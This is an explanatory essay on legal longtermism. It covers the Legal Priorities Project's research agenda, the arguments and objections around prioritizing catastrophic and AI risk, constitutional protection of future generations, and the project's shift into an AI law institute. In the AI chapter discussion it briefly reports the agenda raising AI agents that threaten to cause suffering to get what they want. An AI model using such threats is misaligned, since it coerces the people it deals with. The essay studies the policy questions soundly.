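# Legal longtermism and the case for law that prioritizes catastrophic and AI risks

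## What is legal longtermism, and where did it come from?

Legal longtermism is the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future. It applies longtermism, an idea from moral philosophy, to law. Longtermists hold that the fate of people living centuries or millennia from now should weigh heavily in what we do today. The founding text of legal longtermism is *Legal Priorities Research: A Research Agenda*, which Winter, Schuett and colleagues published in January 2021 on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a small nonprofit with roots at Harvard Law School. They urged legal scholars to rank the world's problems before choosing which to work on, and ranked protecting future generations first. LPP later narrowed its work to artificial intelligence and became the Institute for Law and AI.

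### Longtermism and the risks it is about

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is "a key moral priority of our time" (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away, whereas people who call for long-term thinking about poverty or climate change usually have decades in mind, or perhaps a century. Suppose a government can either repair its roads or pay for a laboratory that would slightly lower the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. Most people would see protecting those alive today as a reason to fund the laboratory. A longtermist would also count everyone who would be born later if humanity survived.

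*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defends a stronger version called "strong longtermism", which holds that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their impact on the long-run future. Someone who thinks the far future is one key priority among several can ask legislators to give it more weight without otherwise changing their agenda. Strong longtermism makes it much harder to justify putting anything else on that agenda first.

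Much longtermist writing concerns existential risk, a term coined by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bliss (2024) reports in *Existential Advocacy* that Bostrom defined existential risks as threats to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction is the plainest example, but the definition also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. The philosopher Toby Ord includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow, and a collapse after which humanity never regains writing, cities or law.

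Catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering harm on a global scale whether or not humanity could recover from it. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in a book they edited on the subject, suggested a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses. COVID-19 passed that threshold but came nowhere near ending humanity. Bliss cites a World Health Organization figure of one death for every 500 people on Earth, or about 15 million.

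Ord's estimates show how much the two categories can differ. Nuclear war and climate change could each kill enormous numbers of people, yet Ord gives each only a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently foreclosing humanity's future over the next century. The figure is 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence. Ord concedes that these numbers are highly speculative, and not all longtermists accept them. Ord puts the total existential risk at 1 in 6, while Bliss reads William MacAskill, another leading longtermist, as putting it below 1 in 100.

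Both terms have since entered American law. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). The U.S. Code requires a detailed assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk within a year of December 23, 2022, and another every ten years. The statutory definition, which lawyers relying on the Act have to use, is narrower than the philosophers'. Ord's permanent tyranny would not count as an existential risk under the Act, though it might well count as a catastrophic one.

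Cause prioritization means comparing problems to decide where extra effort would do the most good. The reliability of the comparison depends on the estimates used. For example, a donor or researcher might weigh work on the dangers of advanced AI against work on poverty, global health or climate change. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on arguments for existential risk from AI, uses this example and points out that if those arguments turn out weaker than longtermists believe, the other causes become relatively more attractive.

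### The definition of legal longtermism

The standard definition comes from Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, who also co-wrote the agenda. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), they use the name for a set of views built around the idea that "law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future", and they cite the agenda as one of two sources for that idea.

This definition is deliberately loose because it covers a set of views. It leaves open how much protection future people should get, what the living should give up to provide it, and which legal route to use, such as a constitutional clause, a safety statute or a lawsuit. It also covers what law ought to do, but not whether law can affect the distant future in any predictable way. Martínez and Winter put that separate question to legal academics in a survey.

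In an interview for Hear This Idea, *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter explained that the survey used "far future" for people living 100 or more years from now. Longtermist philosophers have much longer spans in mind. Under the survey's usage, a person who wants the law to protect the people of 2150 meets the definition of legal longtermism, but they might not care about the year 20,000. Support for legal longtermism in this modest sense therefore does not by itself amount to support for longtermism as philosophers understand it.

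Legal longtermism is also closely related to "institutional longtermism," which *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) defines as the view that we should give significant weight to institutions' very long-term effects when we evaluate them. This standard applies to all institutions, including legal ones. Someone could accept it but still conclude that courts and statutes are poor instruments for helping people in the distant future, and so see much less reason to adopt legal longtermism.

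### How the Legal Priorities Project began

Lawyers had written about catastrophe before. Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004, and Cass Sunstein published *Worst-Case Scenarios* in 2007 and *Averting Catastrophe* in 2021. Bliss calls Posner and Sunstein the two most cited scholars in American legal academia, but finds that neither connected these books to the research on existential risk that Bostrom and others were developing at Oxford. LPP's founders came to the subject through that research.

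The founders of the Legal Priorities Project came to it through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and explicit reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In its launch post of August 2020, the project traced the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the fall of 2018. Winter, who led the project, taught at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM) and held a position at Harvard. The other founding members were Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI; Martínez, at MIT; and Jonas Schuett, at Goethe University Frankfurt. The founders described themselves as "researchers from Harvard University". Bliss writes more specifically that students and a visiting professor at the law school set up the nonprofit in 2020.

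The first funding for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave two rounds on the advice of Effective Giving, an organization that counsels donors. By its launch, LPP had held a seminar at Harvard Law School and organized a summer research fellowship. Its founders hoped to set up a center at a leading American or British law school within two years. At the end of 2022, LPP was still independent and small. Its annual report for that year records spending of about $1.1 million and the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers.

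Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, is the main outside source for this history, but is not fully independent of LPP. Bliss sat in on 59 of LPP's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022, and interviewed 53 people in and around the project. Bliss openly reports moving from observing to taking part in strategy discussions during the study, and LPP's report for 2022 lists Bliss as a senior research fellow on a one-year residency. These ties are a reason to look elsewhere for a rigorous test of LPP's ideas, but they don't make the account unreliable on dates and practices.

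### A field with two levels

LPP's founders also wanted to establish "legal priorities research" as a new field. They described it as having a meta-level, where researchers work out which problems legal scholars should take on, and an object-level, where they do the legal research on those problems.

Choosing problems this way is unusual for lawyers. Those who want to change society mostly choose a cause because of their identity or values, or because a community has asked for help. Bliss found that LPP's members instead started from "cause neutrality", a willingness to work on any problem, and then looked for the one where they could do the most good.

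LPP explained its criteria for choosing focus areas when a reader of the launch post asked whether it had thought of adding nuclear war. The team replied that it was considering nuclear security, but that it wanted problems that were important, tractable and neglected, and nuclear security might be less neglected than the others. The agenda's list of focus areas did not include nuclear security.

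Object-level work looks more like ordinary legal scholarship. In the Hear This Idea interview, Winter gave an example from the law on endangerment. Someone who burns down a house with a stranger inside may face extra punishment even if the stranger is unharmed, because the fire put a real person at risk. If the house was empty, the arsonist may still face punishment for risking that someone was inside. Winter suggested that this logic might extend to a developer who builds transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) without making sure that it will not go horribly wrong, even if nobody can yet specify the danger or name the people it threatens. The suggestion was not tied to a particular statute. To turn it into law, someone doing object-level work would have to find the offense in a given jurisdiction, establish what state of mind it requires, and assess whether a court would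 extend it from arson to software.

The founders presented their field as a branch of global priorities research, in which philosophers and economists study how to do the most good with limited resources. Winter called it the applied version of that research and clarified that it aims to use legal means to address the world's biggest problems. The biggest problems within the legal system, such as overcrowded courts, may rank far lower.

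Winter also pointed out that ranking research questions does not require longtermism. Scholars can rank them using other moral assumptions, as long as they state those assumptions. Legal priorities research is therefore a procedure, to which LPP's researchers brought the view called legal longtermism. A scholar who cared mainly about people alive today could follow the same procedure and end up working on poverty. Someone can therefore object to longtermism without objecting to ranking research questions.

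### The agenda as a document

The agenda has ten authors: Winter, Schuett, Martínez, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Renan Araújo, Nick Hollman, Jeff Sebo, Andrew Stawasz, O'Keefe and Giuliana Rotola. All four founders are among them. Winter and colleagues had hoped to finish in December 2020 and announced the agenda on January 6, 2021. The citation that the legal research blog beSpacific reprinted is dated January 7. LPP published the agenda, which sets out LPP's own program, in its working paper series.

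The text has three parts. In the first, the authors argue that cause prioritization in legal research is important and neglected, then set out their philosophical foundations and their method. Bliss notes that they ground the protection of future generations mainly in utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize overall well-being, but also draw on duty-based ethics and virtue ethics.

The second part covers four focus areas, with proposed research projects and a literature review for each: artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. The launch post four months earlier had listed "extreme risks from climate change" instead of meta-research. Daniel Bertram later wrote a separate chapter on climate change, which LPP counted among its work for 2022.

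The third part covers two areas for further engagement, space governance and animal law. It describes animal lawyers' neglect of the far future and longtermists' neglect of other species as equal mistakes. Sebo and Stawasz later wrote a separate essay on combining animal law and longtermism.

The agenda appears to have remained a working paper. There is no sign that it became a book chapter, or of a paper by the same authors titled simply "Legal Longtermism". The chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* is a different work, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), by Martínez and Winter alone, which presents survey evidence. LPP reported a book contract with Oxford University Press in 2022, but it was for Matthijs Maas's monograph on AI governance. The same report mentioned encyclopedia entries on legal longtermism, which were still under discussion.

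## Why should legal scholars rank problems, and why put the long-term future first?

The agenda's case for ranking problems and putting the long-term future first is at its shortest in the introduction, which readers can also find in the National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a reading packet for a webinar. Winter and colleagues do not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

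1. Legal research can affect large problems.
2. Scholars have limited time and money, so work on one problem comes at the expense of others.
3. Legal scholars seldom compare problems before choosing.
4. Future people matter morally, and there may be very many of them.
5. Some risks would prevent those people from ever living, or would ruin their lives.
6. Law can reduce those risks.

Anyone who accepts premises 1 to 3 has a reason to rank problems. Ranking the long-term future first also requires accepting premises 4 to 6. Winter made the same distinction in the Hear This Idea interview.

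Together, the six premises do not establish the conclusion, because law can reduce many kinds of harm. To put the long-term future first, a scholar also has to believe that an extra year of legal work would do more good on that problem than on others, such as malaria or prison conditions.

### The case for ranking

People usually argue that legal research matters by pointing to famous successes. Unjournal's *Legal scholarship*, a call for participants from an organization that evaluates research, gives the example of Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article, which first articulated a right to privacy. Judges have cited the article in major decisions, including *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court held that states could not ban married couples from using contraception. Effective Thesis' *Law*, a guide for students choosing a research topic, cites Raphael Lemkin,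 who coined the word "genocide" and published it in 1944. Four years later, the United Nations adopted a convention making genocide an international crime.

These cases show that an idea from legal research can have wide influence. They are poor evidence of what an average article achieves, because people remember them for their success. The privacy article was also 75 years old by the time of *Griswold*, and Justice Hugo Black discussed it there in a dissent. Influence this slow may be enough for a right that people will still want in a century, but not for a danger that may arrive within ten years.

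The claim that scholars seldom compare problems has some outside support. Bliss cites Scott Cummings and Deborah Rhode, who observed that public-interest law generally lacks formal processes for setting and ranking objectives. They were writing about advocates, though, and professors may choose problems differently.

In the agenda chapter that the National Academies reprinted, Winter and colleagues found "surprisingly little legal research" on AI's long-term implications and listed eight works as notable exceptions. Cullen O'Keefe, a co-author of the agenda, wrote or co-wrote four of them. This rough count dates from January 2021, before the European Commission proposed its AI Act, so anyone ranking problems now would need a new one.

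Scholars who don't rank problems still end up working on something, usually because of training, habit or funding. This weakens the objection that ranking requires guesses nobody is in a position to make, although the agenda concedes that choosing the most important projects involves a great deal of uncertainty about both facts and values. A better objection is that researchers are not interchangeable. An expert on tax treaties may do more good by improving them than by starting again in biosecurity, even if biosecurity is the bigger problem. The comparison should therefore include a person's skills, which limits how far a general ranking can guide any one scholar.

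### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually rank problems with three tests. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives, which matters because the first people to work on something tend to make the easiest gains. Tractability is how far extra effort would help, and Bliss adds that the effort should not do moral harm that cancels out the benefit.

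An invented example shows how the tests combine. Suppose that completely solving problem A would be worth 1,000 units of good, and completely solving problem B 2,000. A has 1,000 researchers and B has 20. B is harder, so 1% more effort would solve 0.1% of A but only 0.01% of B.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a complete solution | 1,000 units | 2,000 units |
| Researchers now | 1,000 | 20 |
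| Share solved by 1% more effort | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Effort added by one more researcher | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share solved by that researcher | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Good done by that researcher | 0.1 units | 1 unit |

A newcomer does ten times as much good working on problem B as on problem A. B's greater importance doubles the good they do, and its difficulty cuts that to a tenth. But B has only 20 people working on it, compared with 1,000 on A, so an extra person adds 50 times as much.

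B would lose this advantage if its field grew to 200 researchers, because a newcomer would then add only 0.5% to the effort and do 0.1 units of good, the same as on A. B would also lose it if the problem turned out to be ten times harder than expected. Probably no one can estimate the tractability of AI law to within a factor of ten, so a ranking of real problems can be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

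### How LPP changed its mind about AI

LPP's own ranking depended on tractability. Bliss reports from LPP's internal documents that the team at first favored work on engineered pandemics. Such pandemics could kill huge numbers of people, governments were paying them little attention, and there was evidence that lawsuits could help address unsafe laboratories. The team also considered AI highly important and neglected, but thought lawyers could do less about it.

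The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) later shifted its attention to AI as new opportunities for legal and political action appeared. The change was gradual, and in its 2022 report LPP was still asking which legal strategies would best reduce biological risk. According to Bliss, such shifts came out of long group discussions, including a three-day retreat.

When governments start to write rules for AI, other lawyers, lobbyists and academics also take an interest, and the problem becomes less neglected. Under the same three tests, a new legal opening therefore makes AI a better choice than before only if tractability rises by more than neglectedness falls. LPP seems to have considered this when choosing projects. Before deciding whether to comment on a United Nations declaration on future generations, the team debated at length what would happen without its comments and what else its staff could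 do with the time.

### The case for putting the future first

Winter and colleagues begin the agenda by arguing that each generation has inherited better knowledge and stronger institutions from the one before, but that this knowledge has also produced technologies that could prevent future generations from existing. In the text that the National Academies reprinted, they treat COVID-19 as a warning. Scientists sequenced the virus within days and soon found an effective vaccine, yet most national and international institutions failed to contain its spread. A deadlier pandemic might threaten humanity's existence. Future people have no representation in today's political and economic systems, and Winter and colleagues conclude that this "calls for fundamental legal change".

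This argument depends heavily on the number of future people. Schmidt and Barrett report an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, if humanity stays on Earth, we should expect about 10^14 future people, or 10,000 for everyone alive today. Allowing for small chances of space settlement or digital minds raises the estimate to between 10^18 and 10^45. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating these figures with great caution, but even the lowest implies that small changes in risk matter greatly. At 10^14 future people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would mean 100 million more future lives on average.

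Some philosophers reject this step. They hold that extinction would be bad for the people it killed, but that it isn't bad in itself if further people are never born. On that view, the calculation should exclude the 10^14, and the long-term future matters only because of the people who will exist anyway.

The agenda cites Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI and an estimate of 1% to 10% by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Winter and colleagues warn against relying on the precise numbers and conclude only that leading experts think the danger likely enough to take seriously. The size of the risk still matters, because doubts about the danger from AI also weaken the broader case for longtermism, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out.

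The premise that law can reduce these risks gets the least support. The agenda suggests that law could make developers adopt safety measures, or slow them down until they meet certain standards. But the chapter on AI consists largely of open questions about how such rules would work. Scholars can reasonably study whether law would help before they know the answer, but they cannot yet assume that it would.

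### Cluelessness and fading effects

Cluelessness is the objection that we cannot know whether an act's distant effects will be good or bad overall. A related worry is that most effects fade, so a law passed today will make no difference in a thousand years.

Longtermists answer the worry that a law's effects will fade over time by pointing out that extinction is permanent. Bliss makes the same point about existential risks in general, which by definition lock in either extinction or a permanent dystopia. A law that prevented such an outcome would therefore matter for as long as humanity went on to survive.

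This is a weaker answer to cluelessness. Suppose the European Union imposes strict safety rules on AI. Companies elsewhere might adopt the rules for all their products, or governments might compete to attract developers with looser ones. The agenda raises both possibilities but doesn't say which is more likely. If we can't tell either, the permanence of extinction doesn't help, because it increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm of the rules. Greaves and MacAskill themselves list cluelessness among the weakest points of their argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021).

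David Thorstad raises a different difficulty in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). If humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has value v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If r is 1 in 6, which is Ord's figure for total existential risk in the next century, humanity can expect five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, would raise that to six.

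One more century would be well worth having, but its value is far smaller than the benefit longtermists describe. At about 10 billion births a century, five centuries would contain 50 billion people, or 1/2,000 of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth that fraction of the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Reducing a very high risk is therefore no more valuable than reducing a low one by the same fraction.

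To escape this result, longtermists can argue that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Schmidt and Barrett call this hypothesis controversial but think that anyone who looks millions of years ahead arguably has to accept it. The agenda's introduction leans toward it, suggesting that we may be at "a very unusual point in history". Lawyers could help make the hypothesis true, since lasting institutions are one of the few things that might keep the risk low permanently.

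### Is the argument stronger for institutions?

Schmidt and Barrett give four empirical reasons why longtermism may be more convincing as a view about institutions than as a view about what individuals should do:

- Institutions are powerful. The US federal budget for 2022 was about $6 trillion, and governments also make law and hold a monopoly on legal violence.
- Their effects are broad, because a competent and honest government will handle most crises better, including ones that nobody foresaw.
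- They tend to last and to shape what follows them, as the US Constitution has.
- New technology may strengthen all these effects, for instance by helping a dictatorship to watch everyone and stay in power.

These reasons apply directly to law, but there is evidence against the claim that institutions last. Winter said in the Hear This Idea interview that the average constitution survives for only 16 years. The US Constitution is a rare exception, and a clause protecting future people may well disappear before any of them are born.

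Schmidt and Barrett are fairly confident only about what they call medium longtermism, which looks ahead a few thousand years. A government can plausibly improve life over that period, even if we assume nothing about a time of perils. Legal longtermism, as Martínez and Winter define it, requires only medium longtermism.

The power of institutions doesn't by itself show that someone should choose a career in legal research. Schmidt and Barrett say explicitly that they are not telling individual longtermists to work on institutional change. A legislature may be able to affect the next thousand years, but most law professors don't get its attention, which they would need to influence it.

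### The contractualist objection

Some critics, such as Emma Curran, would reject the argument even if we could predict the future much better. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and different people's complaints cannot be added together. A contractualist will save one person from death rather than a hundred people from headaches, because no single headache is as bad as a death.

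Curran then imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can pay for the pills or for Arthur's treatment, but not both. The pills would save 5,000 lives on average. But each of the 100 million can complain only of a 0.005% risk, while Arthur can complain of near-certain death. A contractualist would therefore treat Arthur. Curran argues that long-term projects resemble the pills, since they improve each future person's prospects by a tiny amount.

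A contractualist might instead speak for the 5,000 people who would otherwise die, whoever they turn out to be. Curran replies that this works only if each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. A rogue AI or an asteroid would kill everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which 5,000 people die. That leaves 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur's complaint is stronger than any of them.

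This reasoning seems to rule out too much. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. Most of us think the government should protect the city, even if the money could have saved one patient elsewhere. Curran calls rejecting this view "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite", and offers two ways to avoid it. First, a large program of disaster protection will almost certainly save lives at some point, even if each project probably won't. Second, we know that measures such as earthquake-resistant buildings work, so the chance that they will save someone grows over time. Curran thinks we have no such confidence in attempts to prevent catastrophes in the far future.

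Curran admits that neither reply is complete. A program with a 70% chance of saving lives looks well worth funding, yet a complaint discounted by 30% is weaker than a complaint of certain death. Useless projects could also gain approval if they were bundled into a program that works.

Curran's argument limits the agenda's support from outside utilitarianism but does not remove all of it. Schmidt and Barrett explain that the standard argument needs only a weighty duty to do good, which many non-utilitarians accept. But contractualists who refuse to add up different people's complaints cannot appeal to the huge number of future people, and so lose the main reason for putting the long-term future first. They could still support a law that reliably and greatly reduced a serious risk. Whether AI law could do that is an empirical question that the agenda leaves open.

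### Do governments need longtermism at all?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The United States has about 330 million people, and its agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. By a simplified calculation, a program that lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 330,000 American deaths on average, a benefit worth $3.3 trillion before counting anyone not yet born.

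Shulman and Thornley also argue that the usual longtermist argument goes too far. It implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in existential risk, and no democratic government could adopt that as policy. They expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to be acceptable to voters and to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. They still give longtermism a modest role, because governments can also spend whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of humanity's distant future.

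If they are right, legislators can support much of the agenda without accepting its philosophy. The two approaches lead to different conclusions when a program would change the risk only slightly. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would prevent about three American deaths on average, a benefit worth some $33 million. A longtermist who expects 10^14 future people would count the same reduction as saving a million lives on average.

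Longtermism can also change how problems rank. If a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the AI catastrophe would be twice as bad for people alive today. Nuclear war would then be the greater danger to them if it were more than twice as likely. Longtermists also count everyone who would never be born, and might put AI first even if nuclear war were a hundred times as likely. Winter and colleagues left nuclear security off the agenda's list of focus areas, and a scholar who relied on cost-benefit analysis alone would have a stronger reason to add it than a longtermist would.

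## What does the agenda ask lawyers to work on, and what became of its AI programme?

AI is the first of the agenda's six research areas and the only one its publisher still works on. Winter and colleagues present the AI research mostly as questions. Lawyers could start answering some of them now, but nobody yet knows how to approach others.

### The questions about AI

In the AI chapter, which the National Academies reprinted in full, Winter and colleagues sort existential risks by how the harm would come about. One category is accidents, which are harms that nobody intended. Most of the worry here is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people value. Engineers have to find a way to give a system values it will reliably act on, and somebody has to choose those values. The agenda's questions about the engineering problem are whether safety rules need a new regulator,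 how that regulator would check compliance, and how much to leave to the industry. Lawyers have some experience relevant to choosing the values, because courts often have to balance conflicting interests. Winter and colleagues also ask how far the law could stand in for the values we want an AI to have.

Misuse is deliberate harm. A terrorist group might gain control of AI weapons, or a government might use AI surveillance to suppress its opponents forever. Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse, since surveillance used to catch terrorists would also help a future dictator. The agenda covers both which surveillance techniques to ban and when more surveillance would be justified. It also raises the possibility of AI judges that keep applying today's law after society has changed, which the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls "technological-legal lock-in".

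AI could also make the world more dangerous without accidents or malicious use. If it helped one country find another's nuclear weapons, the second country could no longer count on being able to strike back, and deterrence would weaken. Companies racing each other might neglect safety. The agenda suggests treaties, certification schemes and contracts that commit developers to act responsibly. It also asks when it would be better if governments did not know that someone was building advanced AI. That question looks odd in hindsight, since Winter has gone on to advise a regulator and urge the European Parliament to strengthen it.

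The chapter covers more than existential risk. Winter and colleagues ask when the law should start to protect artificial minds, and what it should do while we are unsure whether those minds matter morally. They also discuss AI agents that might threaten to cause suffering to get what they want. They admit that it is unclear how law could help with this beyond wider extortion laws and treaties.

Their proposals for sharing AI's wealth are more concrete. Under a "Windfall Clause", a company would voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output.

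### Could existing criminal law already apply?

One of the agenda's research questions is whether criminal law already punishes people for raising the risk of an existential accident, with Section 221 of the German Criminal Code as an example. In the interview for Hear This Idea, Winter makes a similar point with a comparison to arson. Endangerment charges are attractive because prosecutors can bring them before anyone gets hurt. A lawsuit for damages usually has to wait for the harm, and after an existential catastrophe there might be no one left to sue and no court to hear the case.

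Section 221 is a poor fit. It applies to someone who puts another person in a helpless situation, or abandons a person in their care, and so exposes that person to a danger of death or serious injury. A court would have to accept that a developer had done this to actual people, and that the danger was real and not just conceivable. The prosecution would also have to prove intent, although under German law it can be enough that the defendant foresaw and accepted the danger. An analogy to arson wouldn't help, because the German constitution forbids courts to extend criminal offenses that way.

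The American offense of reckless endangerment comes closer. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, covers reckless conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. The words "may place" could cover Winter's arsonist even if the house turned out to be empty. To convict an AI developer, a court would still have to accept that:

- training or releasing the system created a substantial risk, although experts disagree widely about its size;
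- the developer was aware of the risk and went ahead anyway;
- the expected benefits did not justify it;
- a law-abiding developer would have behaved very differently.

Awareness may be the easiest of these to prove, since the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. The comparison with a law-abiding developer is probably the hardest, because a company can argue that its competitors do the same. Official safety standards would weaken that argument for companies that ignored them and strengthen the defense of companies that complied.

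### Biology, animals and space

The agenda's chapter on synthetic biology deals first with preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms, then with limiting the damage after a release. The agenda's meta-research questions include whether scholars should concentrate on national, comparative or international law. Winter and colleagues put space governance and animal law in a separate part because they had not yet compared them closely with the other areas. In animal law, they ask whether statutes such as the US Endangered Species Act, which protects species from extinction, could also protect the welfare of individual animals.

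Andrew Stawasz and Jeff Sebo, two of the agenda's co-authors, make a stronger case for animals in Verfassungsblog's *Bridging Legal Longtermism and Animal Law* (2022). They start from an estimate that one sextillion (10^21) animals are alive today, most of them microscopic, such as nematode worms. Even if the average animal mattered only one ten-billionth as much as a human, animals would together count for as much as 100 billion people, more than ten times the human population. The conclusion depends on this weight, which is only an illustration. With a weight a hundred times smaller, humans would count for about eight times as much as all other animals.

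Stawasz and Sebo also connect animal law with space settlement. If people make other planets habitable and settle them, they may bring farmed animals, whereas space stations might hold far fewer animals per human. The legal institutions that will regulate these choices generally treat animals as things.

### Future generations in constitutions

The most developed evidence on institutional design concerns constitutions. Araújo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, examined every national constitution ever written and found that 81 of 196 current constitutions, or 41%, mentioned future generations. According to JESC (2025), a Jesuit social center in Brussels, the constitutions of 15 of the EU's 27 member states commit them to protecting future generations.

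A mention can mean very little. Araújo and Koessler explain in a Verfassungsblog article of the same title (2022) that most references before 1990 were in preambles, beside words such as "liberty" and "posterity". Later clauses more often impose duties on the state, usually to protect the environment. The other common themes are natural resources, public finance and the values of society. Few clauses were written with AI or engineered pandemics in mind.

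Courts have enforced some of these clauses, but only through the rights of living people. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it did not specify how the country would cut emissions after 2030. The court reasoned that delay would lead to severe restrictions on the claimants' own freedom later. It used the constitution's clause on future generations to help interpret those existing rights. Norway's Supreme Court accepted that a similar clause has some legal force, but set a "very high" threshold for using it. Araújo and Koessler found no case in which a court had enforced rights held by future generations themselves.

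Some countries save money for their descendants instead. Nigeria's Future Generations Fund invests so that Nigerians will have savings when the country's oil and gas run out. The authority that manages it, NSIA, gives an investment horizon of more than 20 years on its *Future Generations Fund* page. That is long for an investor, but the people who benefit may well be today's children. *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024) argues that present generations have yet to fulfil their promises to future ones, even though a record number of constitutions and treaties contain them.

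### What is a distant catastrophe worth today?

Constitutions set out duties in general terms, but much of a government's work on risk happens in individual regulations. US agencies often have to justify these by comparing costs with benefits. In these comparisons they discount future effects, counting a dollar of harm for less the later it occurs, partly because money invested today grows. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a loss *L* that occurs in *t* years counts as *L*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today.

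Small differences in the rate matter enormously over long periods. The table applies the formula to a loss of $1 trillion in 200 years. Its last column shows the most an agency should spend today to remove a 1% chance of that loss.

| Discount rate | Value today of the loss | Value of removing a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $19 billion | $190 million |
| 3% | $2.7 billion | $27 million |
| 7% | $1.3 million | $13,000 |

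A safety rule that cost $1 million would be well worth the money at a discount rate of 3%, but not at 7%. Shulman and Thornley's argument for preventing catastrophes mostly avoids this problem because they count deaths that could happen within the next few decades.

The 3% and 7% rates come from Circular A-4, guidance that the White House budget office issued in 2003. The circular also lets agencies try a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with a version that used 2%, and lower rates for very distant effects. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, which brought back the 3% and 7% rates.

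The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) ran a writing competition in 2022 on how cost-benefit analysis should handle catastrophic and existential risks. Alasdair Phillips-Robins won first prize, and Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore each won a second prize. The table assumes that the agency knows the chance of disaster is 1%, but Farber's paper addresses unprecedented events, such as an AI catastrophe, for which there may be no reliable figure. No choice of discount rate can solve that problem. Farber wants the budget office to teach agencies to construct scenarios for such events and to point them to formal methods for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. In its report for 2022, LPP worried that problems with timing and coordination might give the competition less impact than it had hoped.

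### From future generations to AI

In the same report, LPP announced that AI would become more central to its research, partly because of the new openings for AI regulation. It also had reasons to move away from longtermism. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major funder of longtermist causes, collapsed in November 2022, and LPP found that legal academics and policymakers were afterwards less receptive to explicitly longtermist work. LPP also thought it had already made much of the case for protecting future generations in general, and that further research on the subject would achieve less.

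LPP therefore planned no major new projects on general legal protection for future people. It turned toward US law because it thought an American company was most likely to develop transformative AI if the technology arrived soon. It also planned to write more reports, which reach decision-makers faster than journal articles. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, a later account of the organization's history, does not mention FTX and attributes the exclusive focus on AI to the importance of the problem and the shortage of rigorous legal research on it.

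The stated mission also changed. In 2022, LPP aimed to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. LawAI now lists its goals as "security, welfare, and the rule of law". Winter writes in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that today's legal decisions will plausibly shape humanity's path "for decades to come", a much shorter period than longtermists usually have in mind. LawAI's staff may still be longtermists, and an institute that advises politicians of all parties has good reason to choose aims they share. But its donors and clients don't need to accept legal longtermism to support its work.

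The change coincided with rapid growth. LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, over four times LPP's spending in 2022, and ended the year with 28 staff. One team works on US law, one on EU law, and a third, Legal Frontiers, on ideas governments are not yet debating.

### Which AI should a law cover?

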